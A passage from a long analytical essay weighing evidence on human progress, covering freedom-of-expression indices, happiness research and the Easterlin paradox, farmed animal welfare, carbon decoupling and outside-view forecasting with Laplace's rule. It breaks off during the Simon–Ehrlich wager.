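Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) also finds a decline, with freedom falling in 2025 for the 20th consecutive year. It records losses in 54 countries and gains in 35. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit* (2026) reports that the average score for personal expression fell by 17 per cent over those two decades, while the scores for media freedom and the right to a fair legal process each fell by 15 per cent. Personal expression is scored out of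 4, so the average country lost less than 0.7 points. That is a real decline but not a collapse, and the average includes many countries where little changed.

Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives a more dramatic figure. Only 21 per cent of the world's people live in countries that Freedom House rates as Free, down from 46 per cent two decades ago. India's move from Free to Partly Free in 2021 accounts for most of this drop, because India has between a sixth and a fifth of the world's population. Freedom in India declined gradually, but the country's entire population left the Free category at once when its score fell below the threshold for Free.

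Freedom House runs a separate survey of internet freedom, which scores countries on obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reports a 16th consecutive year of decline in internet freedom. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries surveyed and improved in 8. Freedom House paused its coverage of another 34 countries for this edition, so these counts cannot be compared with earlier years.

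Iran had the largest fall. The government shut down the internet for 20 days in January 2026 while it killed thousands of people during mass protests. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, the government cut most of the population off again for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown the survey has recorded. Bangladesh, which has been carrying out reforms since its repressive prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, lost power, had the largest gain for the second year running.

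V-Dem, by contrast, moved Bangladesh into its lowest category, closed autocracy, for 2025. The two judgements are compatible because V-Dem uses that category for countries without multiparty elections for the executive, and an unelected interim government ran Bangladesh that year. People can gain freedom to speak while they have no elected government, which is a reason not to use democracy scores in place of expression scores.

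### Is the decline in the world or in the experts?

V-Dem and Freedom House agree on the direction of change, but their assessments are not independent, because both rely on the judgement of people who read the same news and academic literature. In 2023 the American political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that the experts might have become gloomier while actual conditions stayed much the same. V-Dem's model corrects for one expert being stricter than another, but it treats each expert's strictness as constant over time. If years of headlines about dying democracies made all the experts stricter, their scores would fall everywhere, and the model would record a decline even if conditions had not changed.

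Little and Meng looked for measures that depend less on judgement. They reasoned that if leaders were dismantling democracy, governing parties should be losing fewer elections. They found that these parties had lost at a roughly constant rate since the late 1990s, and that winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached their term limits 234 times. They seriously tried to stay in office in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. An index of twelve such indicators was close to its record high in 2020.

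Little and Meng argued that the evidence for a large worldwide decline in democracy was too weak. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, written in response, goes further and calls earlier claims of decline largely an illusion, produced by disappointment that democracy had stopped expanding. *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) agrees with their critics that democracy is eroding in at least some countries.

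Replying for V-Dem, Knutsen and colleagues argued that general pessimism among experts should lower scores in most countries and on most questions. But between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index fell clearly in only 32 countries, rose in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. The indicators on elections were the least likely to fall, while those on expression, censorship and the repression of civic groups were among the most likely. The researchers also checked whether experts had lowered their earlier ratings. Fewer than 1.4 per cent had changed any, and those who did showed no tendency towards pessimism.

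These tests weaken the charge but do not settle it. Experts may become stricter mainly about countries already in the news, rather than about all countries equally. The questions on expression also require more judgement than questions about the mechanics of voting, so bias would probably appear there first. The check on revised ratings cannot rule out that experts became stricter but applied the new standard only to recent years, which would produce the false decline that Little and Meng describe. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that the model probably could not correct for a shift shared by all of a country's experts. Since 2020, V-Dem has also asked new experts to rate selected years as far back as 1900, which should make their standards more consistent.

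V-Dem's researchers had stronger arguments against the alternative, the twelve objective indicators. Most of these detect only crude abuses. A country can get the top score for having several parties on the ballot while its government buys up the television stations. Knutsen and colleagues add that modern autocrats avoid conspicuous fraud because they know that observers look for it, so the indicators may themselves have become less accurate. Also, 43 per cent of the yearly country records lack data for at least a quarter of the indicators. Little and Meng reply that if leaders had become better at subtle repression, they should have been winning more elections, and they were not.

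This dispute matters less for freedom of expression than for democracy in general, because very little of Little and Meng's evidence is about expression. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, a reply on behalf of Freedom House, similarly attributes the disagreement to the fact that Freedom House scores civil liberties as well as elections. Little and Meng's main evidence on expression comes from the Committee to Protect Journalists, a New York organisation that records attacks on the press. Its records show that governments have jailed more and more journalists since about 2000, which fits the experts' account. The number of journalists murdered began to fall around 2008, which may mean either that governments became milder or that they came to rely on prison instead.

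Little and Meng's data end in 2021 at the latest, so they cannot be used to check what V-Dem and Freedom House report for the years since. Some recent evidence requires little interpretation, such as the length of Iran's shutdowns or the Russian law of February 2026 that allows the security service to cut off the internet whenever the president decrees it. It is therefore fairly clear that freedom of expression has declined, but less certain by how much, and a figure such as "back to 1978" should carry a wide margin of error.

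### Literacy, internet access and self-expression values

Individual expression also depends on skills, means and social acceptance, and most of these have improved enormously.

Economic historians estimate that about one adult in eight could read and write in 1820. According to UNESCO, about seven in eight can today, though some 740 million adults still cannot. The 1820 figure is rough because it is often based on whether people could sign their names. Modern censuses may also count as literate some people who would struggle to read a newspaper. Neither problem is large enough to put the improvement in doubt.

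Internet access spread much faster. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology, estimates that about 1 billion people used the internet in 2005, or 16 per cent of the world's population. By 2025 the number was about 6 billion, or roughly three-quarters. Before the internet, a person who wanted to reach large numbers of strangers needed a publisher, a broadcaster or a printing press. Now a cheap phone is enough to publish, although it does not guarantee an audience.

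Social acceptance is harder to measure. The best-known attempt uses the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative samples of people in repeated waves since 1981 and has now covered more than 100 countries. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to place societies on a scale from survival values to self-expression values. People score towards the self-expression end if they

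- put free speech and a say in government ahead of stable prices and public order,
- have signed a petition or would sign one,
- think that homosexuality can be justifiable,
- believe that most people can be trusted, and
- describe themselves as happy.

Inglehart and Welzel found that self-expression values had risen in nearly all rich democracies since the early 1980s. Younger people held these values more strongly than older people and did not abandon them as they aged, which suggests that much of the rise came from one generation replacing another. In Russia and several other former Soviet republics, the values declined during the economic collapse of the 1990s. Inglehart and Welzel concluded that people give more weight to freedom and self-expression once they can take survival for granted. If so, rising living standards contributed to the demand for free expression, and a severe loss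 of economic security could reduce it.

One weakness of the scale is that it includes trust and happiness, and a person can become happier without being any freer to speak. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods argued in 2016 that the questions measure a single underlying attitude only in a small group of rich democracies, so scores from elsewhere are not comparable. Welzel and Inglehart replied that the scores should be judged by whether they predict other things about a country, such as how democratic it is, and that they do. Surveys also depend on honest answers, which people under a repressive government may not give. The finding is strongest for the rich democracies, where acceptance of gay people, for example, has grown greatly within one lifetime.

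Even where self-expression values are widespread, they have not been enough to protect expression. V-Dem now finds more media self-censorship and less academic and cultural freedom than ten years ago in countries including the United Kingdom and the United States.

### More means, less protection

Until about the turn of the century, the means of expression and its protection grew together. Since then, the means have kept growing while protection has declined. Democracy for the average person peaked in 2003 on V-Dem's scale. About 1 billion people used the internet in 2005, and some 5 billion more have gone online during the decline.

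Most internet users live under governments that V-Dem classes as autocratic. About 2.2 billion people live in democracies, so even if all of them were online, at least 3.8 billion of the world's 6 billion internet users would live in autocracies. Autocracies vary a great deal, and an Indian with a phone can say far more than a North Korean. Still, V-Dem's figures suggest that the average person has gained very powerful means of expression since 1978 but no lasting improvement in political protection.

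Whether people are freer to express themselves depends on what they want to express. Almost everywhere, people who want to share songs, jokes, recipes or religious advice are far better off than in 1978. Critics of the government can also reach many more people, but often at greater risk, because the same technology lets the police see their criticism. Vesteinsson describes a case in which police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme that made light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The police would probably never have heard about the joke if he had made it in a bar.

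New rules can also make it harder to speak anonymously. By June 2026, ten of the 38 countries in Freedom House's internet survey had proposed, passed or begun to enforce laws that require social media companies and similar services to check users' ages. Governments usually cite child safety, which is a serious aim. But a Turkish bill would run the checks through the state's digital identity system. That would attach a real name to every social media account in a country that regularly imprisons people for what they post.

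Literacy and internet access, the two great gains in the means of expression, also differ in how easily a government can take them away. A government cannot undo people's ability to read by decree, but it can license, pressure or shut down the companies that provide internet connections. In May 2026, Iranian telecommunications companies began offering connections to the global internet again, at five times the normal price and only to customers who agreed to let the authorities monitor their use.

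## Happiness, animals and the environment: what the averages leave out

On average, people are richer, longer-lived and better connected than their grandparents were. To conclude that the world got better, one must also assume that these gains improved people's lives, that other creatures did not lose more than people gained, and that later generations will not suffer as a result. Figures on income, mortality and internet access cannot establish any of this.

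### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that, in American surveys, rich people were happier than poor people, but Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer. The modern version, in Easterlin and O'Connor's *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020), is that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but countries whose incomes grow faster do not gain more happiness than others over the long run. Their main explanation is social comparison. If people judge their income against what others have, a raise for one person makes that person happier, but a raise for everyone changes little.

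"Happiness" in this debate usually means how people rate their lives as a whole. The Gallup World Poll, for instance, asks people where they stand on an imaginary ladder, where 0 is the worst possible life for them and 10 is the best.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, replied that earlier researchers had mistaken a shortage of evidence for evidence that there was no link. The first comparisons covered only a handful of countries, often with similar incomes. Many researchers had also plotted happiness against income in dollars, which produces a curve that flattens among rich countries and looks like a ceiling. The economist Richard Layard put that ceiling at about 15,000 dollars per person. Stevenson and Wolfers used the logarithm of income instead. Across 131 countries in 2006, the results fell close to a straight line, with no sign of a ceiling:

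life evaluation = *a* + *b* × ln(income)

On such a line, every doubling of income adds the same amount, *b* × ln 2. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *World Happiness Report 2026*, estimate *b* at 0.297 points on the ladder, so a doubling adds 0.297 × 0.693, or about 0.21 points. A country that goes from 2,000 to 4,000 dollars per person gains 0.21 points, and so does one that goes from 40,000 to 80,000, though the second increase is twenty times as large in dollars.

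That estimate holds health, social support and three other factors fixed, so it leaves out any happiness that growth brings by improving them. Stevenson and Wolfers held nothing else fixed, and their fitted line implies a gain of about 0.6 points per doubling of income. Neither figure proves that income causes the difference, since rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

The logarithmic curve supports the optimists in one respect, because more income always helps. But at 0.21 points per doubling, a country would have to become 29 times richer to gain one point on the ladder through income alone. If the same curve holds for individuals, an extra 1,000 dollars a year adds 0.21 points for someone who has 1,000 and 0.003 points for someone who has 100,000. So if the income from advanced AI went mostly to people who were already rich, average income could rise sharply with little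 change in average life evaluation.

Easterlin and his supporters reply that comparing countries in a single year cannot show what growth does over time. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so data covering only a few years can also mislead. Easterlin and O'Connor therefore estimated each country's long-run trend in happiness and checked whether happiness rose faster where the economy grew faster. They found no significant relation in 54 countries with an average of 28 years of data, or in 96 countries with an average of 14. On their estimates, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take 500 to 1,000 years to raise happiness by one point.

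Those numbers are less damning than they sound. Even on Stevenson and Wolfers's much steeper line, the same extra growth would take about 120 years to add a point, because it takes that long to make a country just over three times richer than it would otherwise have been. So the two sides' estimates differ by a factor of roughly four to eight, and the data are thin, with only about five surveys per country in the longer dataset. Easterlin and O'Connor's result also depends on excluding formerly communist countries whose surveys began near the bottom of their economic collapse in the 1990s. They have a good reason to exclude these countries, since the surveys captured only the recovery, but including them produces a significant positive relation between growth and happiness. In Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox, Again*, Wolfers concedes that the evidence over time is noisy and argues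 that it therefore cannot prove that growth fails to make people happier.

*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) still defends the paradox. It adds that growth has not helped poor countries more than rich ones over time, although the logarithmic curve predicts that it should. Life satisfaction in India, for example, stagnated during decades of rapid growth. But O'Connor also stresses that happiness has risen over long periods in most countries, and that the question is why. Easterlin credited full employment and the welfare state. Other researchers O'Connor cites found that growth is more likely to go with rising happiness where inequality isn't increasing.

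The dispute weakens the part of the progress argument that rests on income. Growth probably raises life satisfaction somewhat, but how much is uncertain and may depend on jobs and safety nets. If Easterlin was right that full employment makes people happier, a country that grew quickly by replacing workers with machines could become richer while its people became less happy.

### Happiness since 2006

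The newest survey results show that people have become happier in most countries but less happy in much of the West. Helliwell and colleagues compared average life evaluations in 2023–2025 with those in 2006–2010. Of 136 countries, 79 had become significantly happier and 41 significantly less happy. Most of the countries that gained a point or more are in central and eastern Europe, though China, Vietnam and Togo also gained a lot. Most of those that lost more than a point are in or near war zones. Among Western industrial countries, 15 became less happy and four became happier, although most of them are richer than they were. Negative emotions have also become more common in every region, though anger has become rarer.

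Young people show the same split. In 85 of the 136 countries, people under 25 rate their lives higher than people of that age did in 2006–2010. But in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, their ratings have fallen by an average of 0.86 points. By the *World Happiness Report*'s estimate of how income affects life ratings, a country's income would have to fall by about 95 per cent to produce a drop that large.

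Many people blame social media, which would mean that part of the growth in people's means of expression has made the young less happy. In a survey of 15-year-olds in 47 countries, girls in western Europe who spent more than seven hours a day on social media rated their lives almost a point lower than those who spent less than one. Helliwell and colleagues think heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries, but not all of it. Young people use social media about as much in places where they have become happier. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school was four times as large as the gap between light and heavy users.

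These comparisons go back only about twenty years, and there is little good evidence on how happy people were before the mid-twentieth century. In *Has life gotten better?*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed Our World in Data's charts to see which aspects of life had improved over the past two centuries. He found large and consistent gains in nutrition, physical health and education, but mental health looked mostly flat. Suicide rates are about where they were in 1950, and depression and anxiety disorders show no clear trend since 1990.

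### Do people adapt to their gains?

Trends may be flat because people get used to whatever they have. Danaher calls this the treadmill critique and traces it to the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought that people form a new desire as soon as they satisfy an old one. The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses it to challenge hopes of radical improvement through technology. Psychologists have found that individuals often drift back towards their earlier level of well-being after a gain, and Agar argues that whole societies can too. If so, each generation treats its parents' luxuries as necessities and is no more content than its parents were.

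Danaher replies that adaptation can cancel only some kinds of gain. Someone who lives to 150 is better off than someone who dies at 70, even if both are equally satisfied on an average day. Less disease and less absolute poverty are also improvements, even if people stop noticing them. Agar concedes that subjective satisfaction may be the only value vulnerable to this objection. Danaher adds, more speculatively, that technology might one day raise the level of well-being people return to.

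The reply about longer life is convincing, especially because happiness surveys reach only people who are alive. Suppose the average rating of life was 6 in 1950 and is still 6 today. A newborn could now expect 73 years at that level instead of 46, but the average would not show this gain. A child who survives measles just adds one more ordinary answer to the survey.

People also adapt only partly to their circumstances. Afghanistan's average score fell by almost 2.7 points, to 1.4, between the 2013 and 2026 editions of the *World Happiness Report*, while Togo's rose by almost 1.4. Such large differences would not last if people adapted fully. Some apparent adaptation may also be a change in how people use the scale. Respondents compare their lives with the best possible life "for you", so someone who has seen more of what is possible may give the same life a lower score. The treadmill critique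 therefore does not undermine the argument from health and survival, and mainly counts against promises that more goods and services will keep making comfortable people happier.

### Farmed animals

Karnofsky concludes that life has got better "for humans (not for animals)". The exception is due to factory farming, which spread in the twentieth century and keeps very large numbers of animals in crowded conditions. It also helped to make meat and eggs cheap, so some of the improvement in human diets came from farming methods that harm animals. Karnofsky leaves animals out of the charts that summarise the history of human well-being because including them makes the overall picture too hard to judge.

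According to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about nine in ten of them chickens. Governments record farmed fish by weight, so researchers have to infer the number. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019, not counting shrimp.

The researcher Kyle Fish has roughly estimated the combined welfare of humans and animals. For each species, Fish multiplied three numbers: how many individuals are alive, how intensely they can feel compared with a human, and how good or bad their lives are on a scale from −1 to 1. The intensity figures come mostly from Rethink Priorities, an organisation that researches animal welfare. It estimates that the range between a chicken's best and worst possible experiences is about a third of a human's. Fish assumed that the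 average human life improved from 0.4 to 0.6 between 1961 and 2021, while the average chicken's life stayed at −0.5.

Counting only people and chickens shows how the calculation works. In 1961 there were about 1.3 farmed chickens alive for every person, and by 2021, according to Kyle Fish's figures, there were more than four.

| Welfare per person alive | 1961 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 |
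| That person's share of chickens | 1.3 × 0.332 × (−0.5) = −0.22 | 4 × 0.332 × (−0.5) = −0.66 |
| *Total* | 0.18 | −0.06 |

On these numbers, the growth in chicken farming has reduced total welfare by more than human gains have raised it. Including pigs, cattle, fish and shrimp lowers the total further.

In this simplified version, small changes make the 2021 total positive. Lowering the chicken's intensity from 0.332 to just under 0.3 is enough, and so is rating the average chicken's life at −0.4 instead of −0.5. That rating is a judgement, and chickens can't tell us whether it is right. Kaufman reran the full calculation with lower weights for animals in *Weighing Animal Worth*. Dividing the weights by three made total welfare roughly flat over the period, and dividing them by ten made it rise. Changes of this size are well within the uncertainty. The weights assume that only pleasure and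 pain matter, and Rethink Priorities has suggested that a theory that also values things like friendship and knowledge could lower them by a factor of three, perhaps even ten.

Kaufman also suspects that people who choose to study animals' moral weight tend to value animals highly from the start. One of Rethink Priorities' chief executives answered that he had begun by valuing a year of human life at about 300 times a year of chicken life, and that the organisation's research had lowered that to about three times. The calculation leaves out wild animals, which could change the result in either direction, because farming has replaced much of their habitat and nobody knows whether their lives are good on balance.

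Whether things got worse for animals depends much less on these assumptions. If most factory-farmed animals can suffer and have bad lives, there is far more of this suffering than in 1961, whatever weight one gives it. So the record supports the claim that life got better for people, but not that it got better for every creature human technology affects. Anyone who thinks animals matter morally has to limit the progress argument to humans or show that the human gains outweigh the animals' losses.

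### Growth and carbon emissions

Environmental damage raises a different problem, because much of the harm falls on people who are not yet alive. Optimists reply that people are learning to produce more with less, which economists call decoupling. Decoupling is relative when resource use or pollution grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute when the total falls while the economy grows.

Danaher gives the example of aluminium drinks cans, which weighed 85 grams when they were introduced in the 1950s and less than 13 grams by 2011. Each can weighs about 85 per cent less, but total aluminium use still rises if people use more than about seven times as many cans. Critics whom Danaher cites say there are many cases of relative decoupling like this, but very few of absolute decoupling.

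Global carbon dioxide emissions fit the critics' description. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated that emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose by about 1 per cent in 2025, to a record of about 38 billion tonnes. The world economy grew by about 3 per cent. Since 1990 the economy has roughly tripled, while these emissions have risen by about two-thirds, so emissions per dollar of output have fallen by over 40 per cent.

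Absolute decoupling does happen in individual countries. The Global Carbon Project counted 35 countries that had reduced their emissions over the previous decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as ten years earlier. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990. Part of the fall came from importing goods now made abroad, but Britain's emissions have fallen even counting those imports.

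Relative decoupling cannot stop global warming. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the planet keeps warming until net emissions are close to zero. GDP and the Human Development Index don't subtract this damage, so they overstate how much of the past century's progress came without later harm. The gains were still real, including the lives saved by vaccines kept cold with coal power. But the environmental record weakens the forecast that they will continue, since growth can keep improving lives only if absolute decoupling spreads from some countries to the whole world.

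Optimists such as the writer Ramez Naam think growth will continue without fossil fuels, because it depends on ideas more than on any particular fuel, and economies have changed fuels before. Advanced AI could speed up the next change by making research cheaper, but it could also make emissions harder to cut by speeding up growth. If the world economy grew by 10 per cent a year, emissions per dollar of output would have to fall by about 9 per cent a year to keep total emissions from rising, compared with a fall of about 2 per cent in 2025.

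## What a past trend can and cannot predict

Suppose human life has improved on balance, despite the harm to animals and the climate. The simplest way to forecast from that record is to extend the trend without asking what caused it. Forecasters call this an outside view, meaning a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, without a theory of the case at hand. The past cases the forecaster treats as similar are the reference class.

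An outside view, which forecasts from the past record, guards against wishful or gloomy stories about why this time is different. But its answer can change with the starting date. The average person's level of democracy, for example, is about the same as in 1978 but well below its 2003 peak. Living standards have improved since almost any date after 1820, so the choice of starting date matters mainly when the record goes back further.

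Karnofsky checked the 73 charts in the part of *Enlightenment Now* that argues that life has improved. Only six start before 1700, and only one, on the size of the world economy, starts before 1300. That range is reasonable for a book about the centuries since the Enlightenment, but such charts can't show whether life tends to improve as people gain knowledge and power or has merely done so during one short and unusual period.

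### Life before 1800

Karnofsky tried to reconstruct the whole history of human quality of life. In this account, life probably got worse for the average person when farming began to spread, around 10,000 BCE. The trend from then until about 1700 is unclear. Life then improved rapidly, and it is now better than ever.

Early living standards were low, according to Karnofsky's *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, which relies mostly on modern societies that live by hunting and gathering. On average, about 20 per cent of children in these societies die before the age of one, and 35 per cent die before 15. Men in most of these societies average less than 160 centimetres in height, which suggests poor nutrition in childhood. In three nomadic groups, violence killed between 42 and 330 people per 100,000 each year, compared with a worldwide rate today of between 7 and 35, depending on the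 estimate. Modern foragers are an imperfect guide to ancient ones, partly because many of them live on land that nobody else wanted.

Farming allowed many more people to live in one place, but it doesn't seem to have made them healthier. Karnofsky's *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* finds that child mortality and height were about the same among foragers as in farming societies thousands of years later. Settled societies also had stronger hierarchies, often kept slaves, and may have had twice the rate of violent death. There is little evidence of any kind for thousands of years after the change to farming. The few available series suggest that child mortality was flat from about 400 BCE, and that average income did not grow between 500 BCE and 1000 CE. Income then rose by about 20 per cent by 1300 and another 20 per cent by 1700.

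Karnofsky says the summary chart is a subjective guess. It mostly tracks the logarithm of income per person, but it rates early foragers higher than their income alone would. Karnofsky assumed that 75 per cent of people before farming lived in nomadic and fairly equal bands, and treated that way of life as equivalent to four times the income. The multiplier was "somewhat arbitrary", and Karnofsky wanted the result to stay well below today's quality of life. The chart's fall at the start of farming therefore comes from these assumptions, and the case that quality of life actually fell has to rest on the evidence about hierarchy, slavery and violence.

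New evidence could make the long-run trend look better or worse. Studies of skeletons suggest that prehistoric people lived about 20 years on average, compared with about 35 in modern foraging societies. If the prehistoric figure is right, health may have improved slowly through most of history. Some anthropologists also argue that many early foragers already lived in settled, unequal groups. If so, farming changed less than Karnofsky supposes. Good evidence that foragers were happier than people are now could instead make technological progress as a whole look like a loss, but nobody has such evidence. Karnofsky lists happiness, mental health, friendship and job satisfaction before 1800 as unknown.

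The claim that little improved before industrialisation is on firmer ground. Luke Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, charted six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE:

- life expectancy
- GDP per person
- the share of people in extreme poverty
- the energy each person uses in food, fuel and materials
- the capacity to wage war, as a stand-in for technological power
- the share of people living in democracies

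All six measures barely move until about 1800 and then change sharply. Life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years higher. In the estimates Muehlhauser used, GDP per person stayed at or below about $200 (in 1990 prices) until after 1800, but was more than $6,500 by 2000.

Some of the early flatness comes from how Muehlhauser filled gaps in the data. He drew early life expectancy as a gentle slope through the rough range historians give, and he set democracy at zero before 1800 because the dataset starts then. He also found no usable long-run figures for happiness or slavery. Slavery probably followed a different course, since it expanded enormously with the international slave trade and then collapsed. But better data would have to be very different to change the main result, because the gains since 1800 are much larger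 than any plausible earlier ones.

### The Malthusian trap

People invented iron tools, water mills and the printing press before 1800, yet they stayed very poor. The usual explanation goes back to Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who argued in 1798 that some people would always live in want. In the model economists have built on his work, the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before, and income per person falls as the population grows. When people earn more, more of their children survive. If an invention raises incomes, the population therefore grows until income falls back to the level at which births equal deaths.

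Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, start from a simple formula for wages in such an economy:

wage = (1 − *a*) × *A* × (*Z* / *L*)^*a*

Here *A* is productivity, *Z* is the amount of land and *L* is the number of workers. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly wages fall as the land becomes more crowded. Suppose *a* is one half and new inventions double *A*. Wages double at first, and the population starts to grow. By the time there are four times as many workers, (*Z* / *L*)^½ has halved and wages are back where they started.

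The same formula implies that a plague makes the survivors richer. With *a* at one half, halving the population raises wages by 41 per cent. Our World in Data's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020) describes this effect in England after the Black Death arrived in 1348. The population fell from 4.8 million to 2.6 million within three years, and the survivors could abandon the worst farmland. By the end of the century, average income had risen by almost half. Between 1450 and 1650 the English economy more than doubled, but the population grew just as fast, so average income did not rise. Output did not grow fast enough for population and average income to rise together until about 1685.

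Bouscasse and colleagues estimated English productivity since 1250 from records of wages and population. They found no growth before 1600, about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. They also found that the Malthusian mechanism worked slowly, with the population needing more than a century to recover half its losses after a plague. A few centuries of modest invention could therefore raise wages to several times their usual level before population growth brought them down.

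Someone who relied on the trend alone two hundred years into an earlier golden age would have predicted continued progress and been wrong. The modern rise is much larger, with average income in England now about 24 times its level in the centuries after the Black Death. There is also good reason to think that population growth will not cancel it, because families in rich countries have few children. But that reason is a theory about causes, which an outside view leaves out.

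Malthus made the opposite mistake when he forecast that poverty would persist. He had thousands of years of evidence, but England had already begun to escape it when he wrote. His error is encouraging for optimists, but his model also weakens the simple claim that better technology makes people better off, since for most of history better technology mainly increased the population.

### Laplace's rule of succession

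The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for turning a count of past cases into a probability. Suppose that something has succeeded *s* times in *n* trials, and that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*. Suppose also that, before seeing any results, we consider all values of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. After the results are in, each value of *p* gets a weight of *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*), which is larger for values that make those results more likely. The weighted average of *p* is then the probability that the next trial succeeds:

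(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If life improved in each of the twenty decades since the 1820s, the chance that it will improve in the next one is 21/22, or about 95 per cent, under Laplace's rule of succession. An optimist might count decades in this way, but a sceptic might instead count changes in the basis of the economy. There have been two, the shifts to farming and to industry. If farming made life worse and industry made it better, the same rule gives a chance of 2/4, or one half, that the next change will be good.

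| Past cases | Good cases | All cases | Chance that the next is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades since the 1820s | 20 | 20 | 21/22 |
| The same period, counted in centuries | 2 | 2 | 3/4 |
| Economic transitions, if farming made life worse | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Economic transitions, if farming made life better | 2 | 2 | 3/4 |

Every row uses the same formula, so the differences come entirely from the reference class. Counting in decades gives a high figure partly because it treats each decade as an independent trial, even though the twenty decades shared the same industrial economy and many of the same institutions. Counting the same two centuries in years would raise the estimated chance of a good next year to 201/202 without adding any evidence.

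The two transitions are a better match for advanced AI if, as Crawford expects, it changes the basis of production. But two cases tell us very little. With one good transition and one bad one, the rule gives one half, the same as it gives with no cases at all. This result also depends on Karnofsky's uncertain verdict on farming. And the first farmers had no modern science, courts or elections to help them deal with the change.

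Crawford's point that growth sped up after each transition rests on the same two cases. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, reports that the economist Robin Hanson extended this pattern and calculated that the world economy could eventually double about every two weeks. But farming also sped up growth, and it may have left the average person worse off.

Whether to count decades or transitions depends on whether we judge advanced AI to be another invention of the industrial age or the start of a new age, and we can't settle that by counting.

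### How long will democracy last?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, applied the outside view to democracy in an essay. For most of the five thousand years since the first states emerged, nearly all states were dictatorships. Democracy has been common for only about two hundred years, and trends of that length have ended before. Democracy in ancient Greece largely died out after a few centuries. Witch-hunting in Europe spread rapidly in the sixteenth century but had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

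Garfinkel estimated an 80 per cent chance that, if people still exist and largely govern themselves in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of them will live in democracies than today. He later lowered this to 65 per cent and described the number as mostly made up. He said the estimate rested mainly on how rare democracy has been, though he also had a theory about how automation might harm it.

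One reader objected that Garfinkel had conflated two questions. The first is how common democracy has been, and the answer is clearly discouraging. The second is how often trends that have already lasted two centuries later reverse, and for this Garfinkel had given examples but no count. Such trends could "often" reverse even if only 5 per cent of them did, provided there were enough of them. The reader suggested compiling a database of historical trends. Garfinkel agreed that it would help, but warned that historians may overlook trends that soon faded, which would make trends in general look more durable than they are.

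If democracy was common in only the two most recent of the last fifty centuries, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a 3/52 chance, or about 6 per cent, of being common in the next. But the rule ignores the order of events, so it would give the same answer if the two democratic centuries had come first and dictatorship had prevailed ever since, even though hardly anyone would make the same forecast in both cases.

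Other choices of reference class are more favourable to democracy. Another reader pointed out that many foragers seem to have made decisions together, so autocracy might be the exception over the whole of human history. Political scientists usually compare modern democracies with one another. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds that between 1920 and 2019, democracies that had begun to erode survived more often than they broke down. Daniel Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimates that the risk of a breakdown in the United States is extremely low, based on what happened to similar countries. The country's V-Dem scores have since fallen steeply, a large decline for a country in such a safe reference class, though not a breakdown. These studies also attribute much of democracy's resilience to wealth and economic development, so their results apply to the distant future only if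 those conditions still protect democracy.

### Failed predictions of doom

Optimists can use the outside view too, by counting failed predictions of disaster. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes one whose date passed last month. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on that date. Population growth instead began to slow within a decade or so, and about 8 billion people were alive on the day.

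The biologist Paul Ehrlich made the best-known failed predictions of disaster. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he also said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, while deaths from famine have fallen. False alarms can also do harm. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) points out that Ehrlich wanted the United States to help India sterilise men by force.

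The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich underestimated people. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which rewards anyone who finds more of it, uses less or invents a substitute. Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper, and let Ehrlich choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bought, on paper, 200 dollars' worth of each on 29 September 1980. If the basket cost more than 1,000 dollars ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him.

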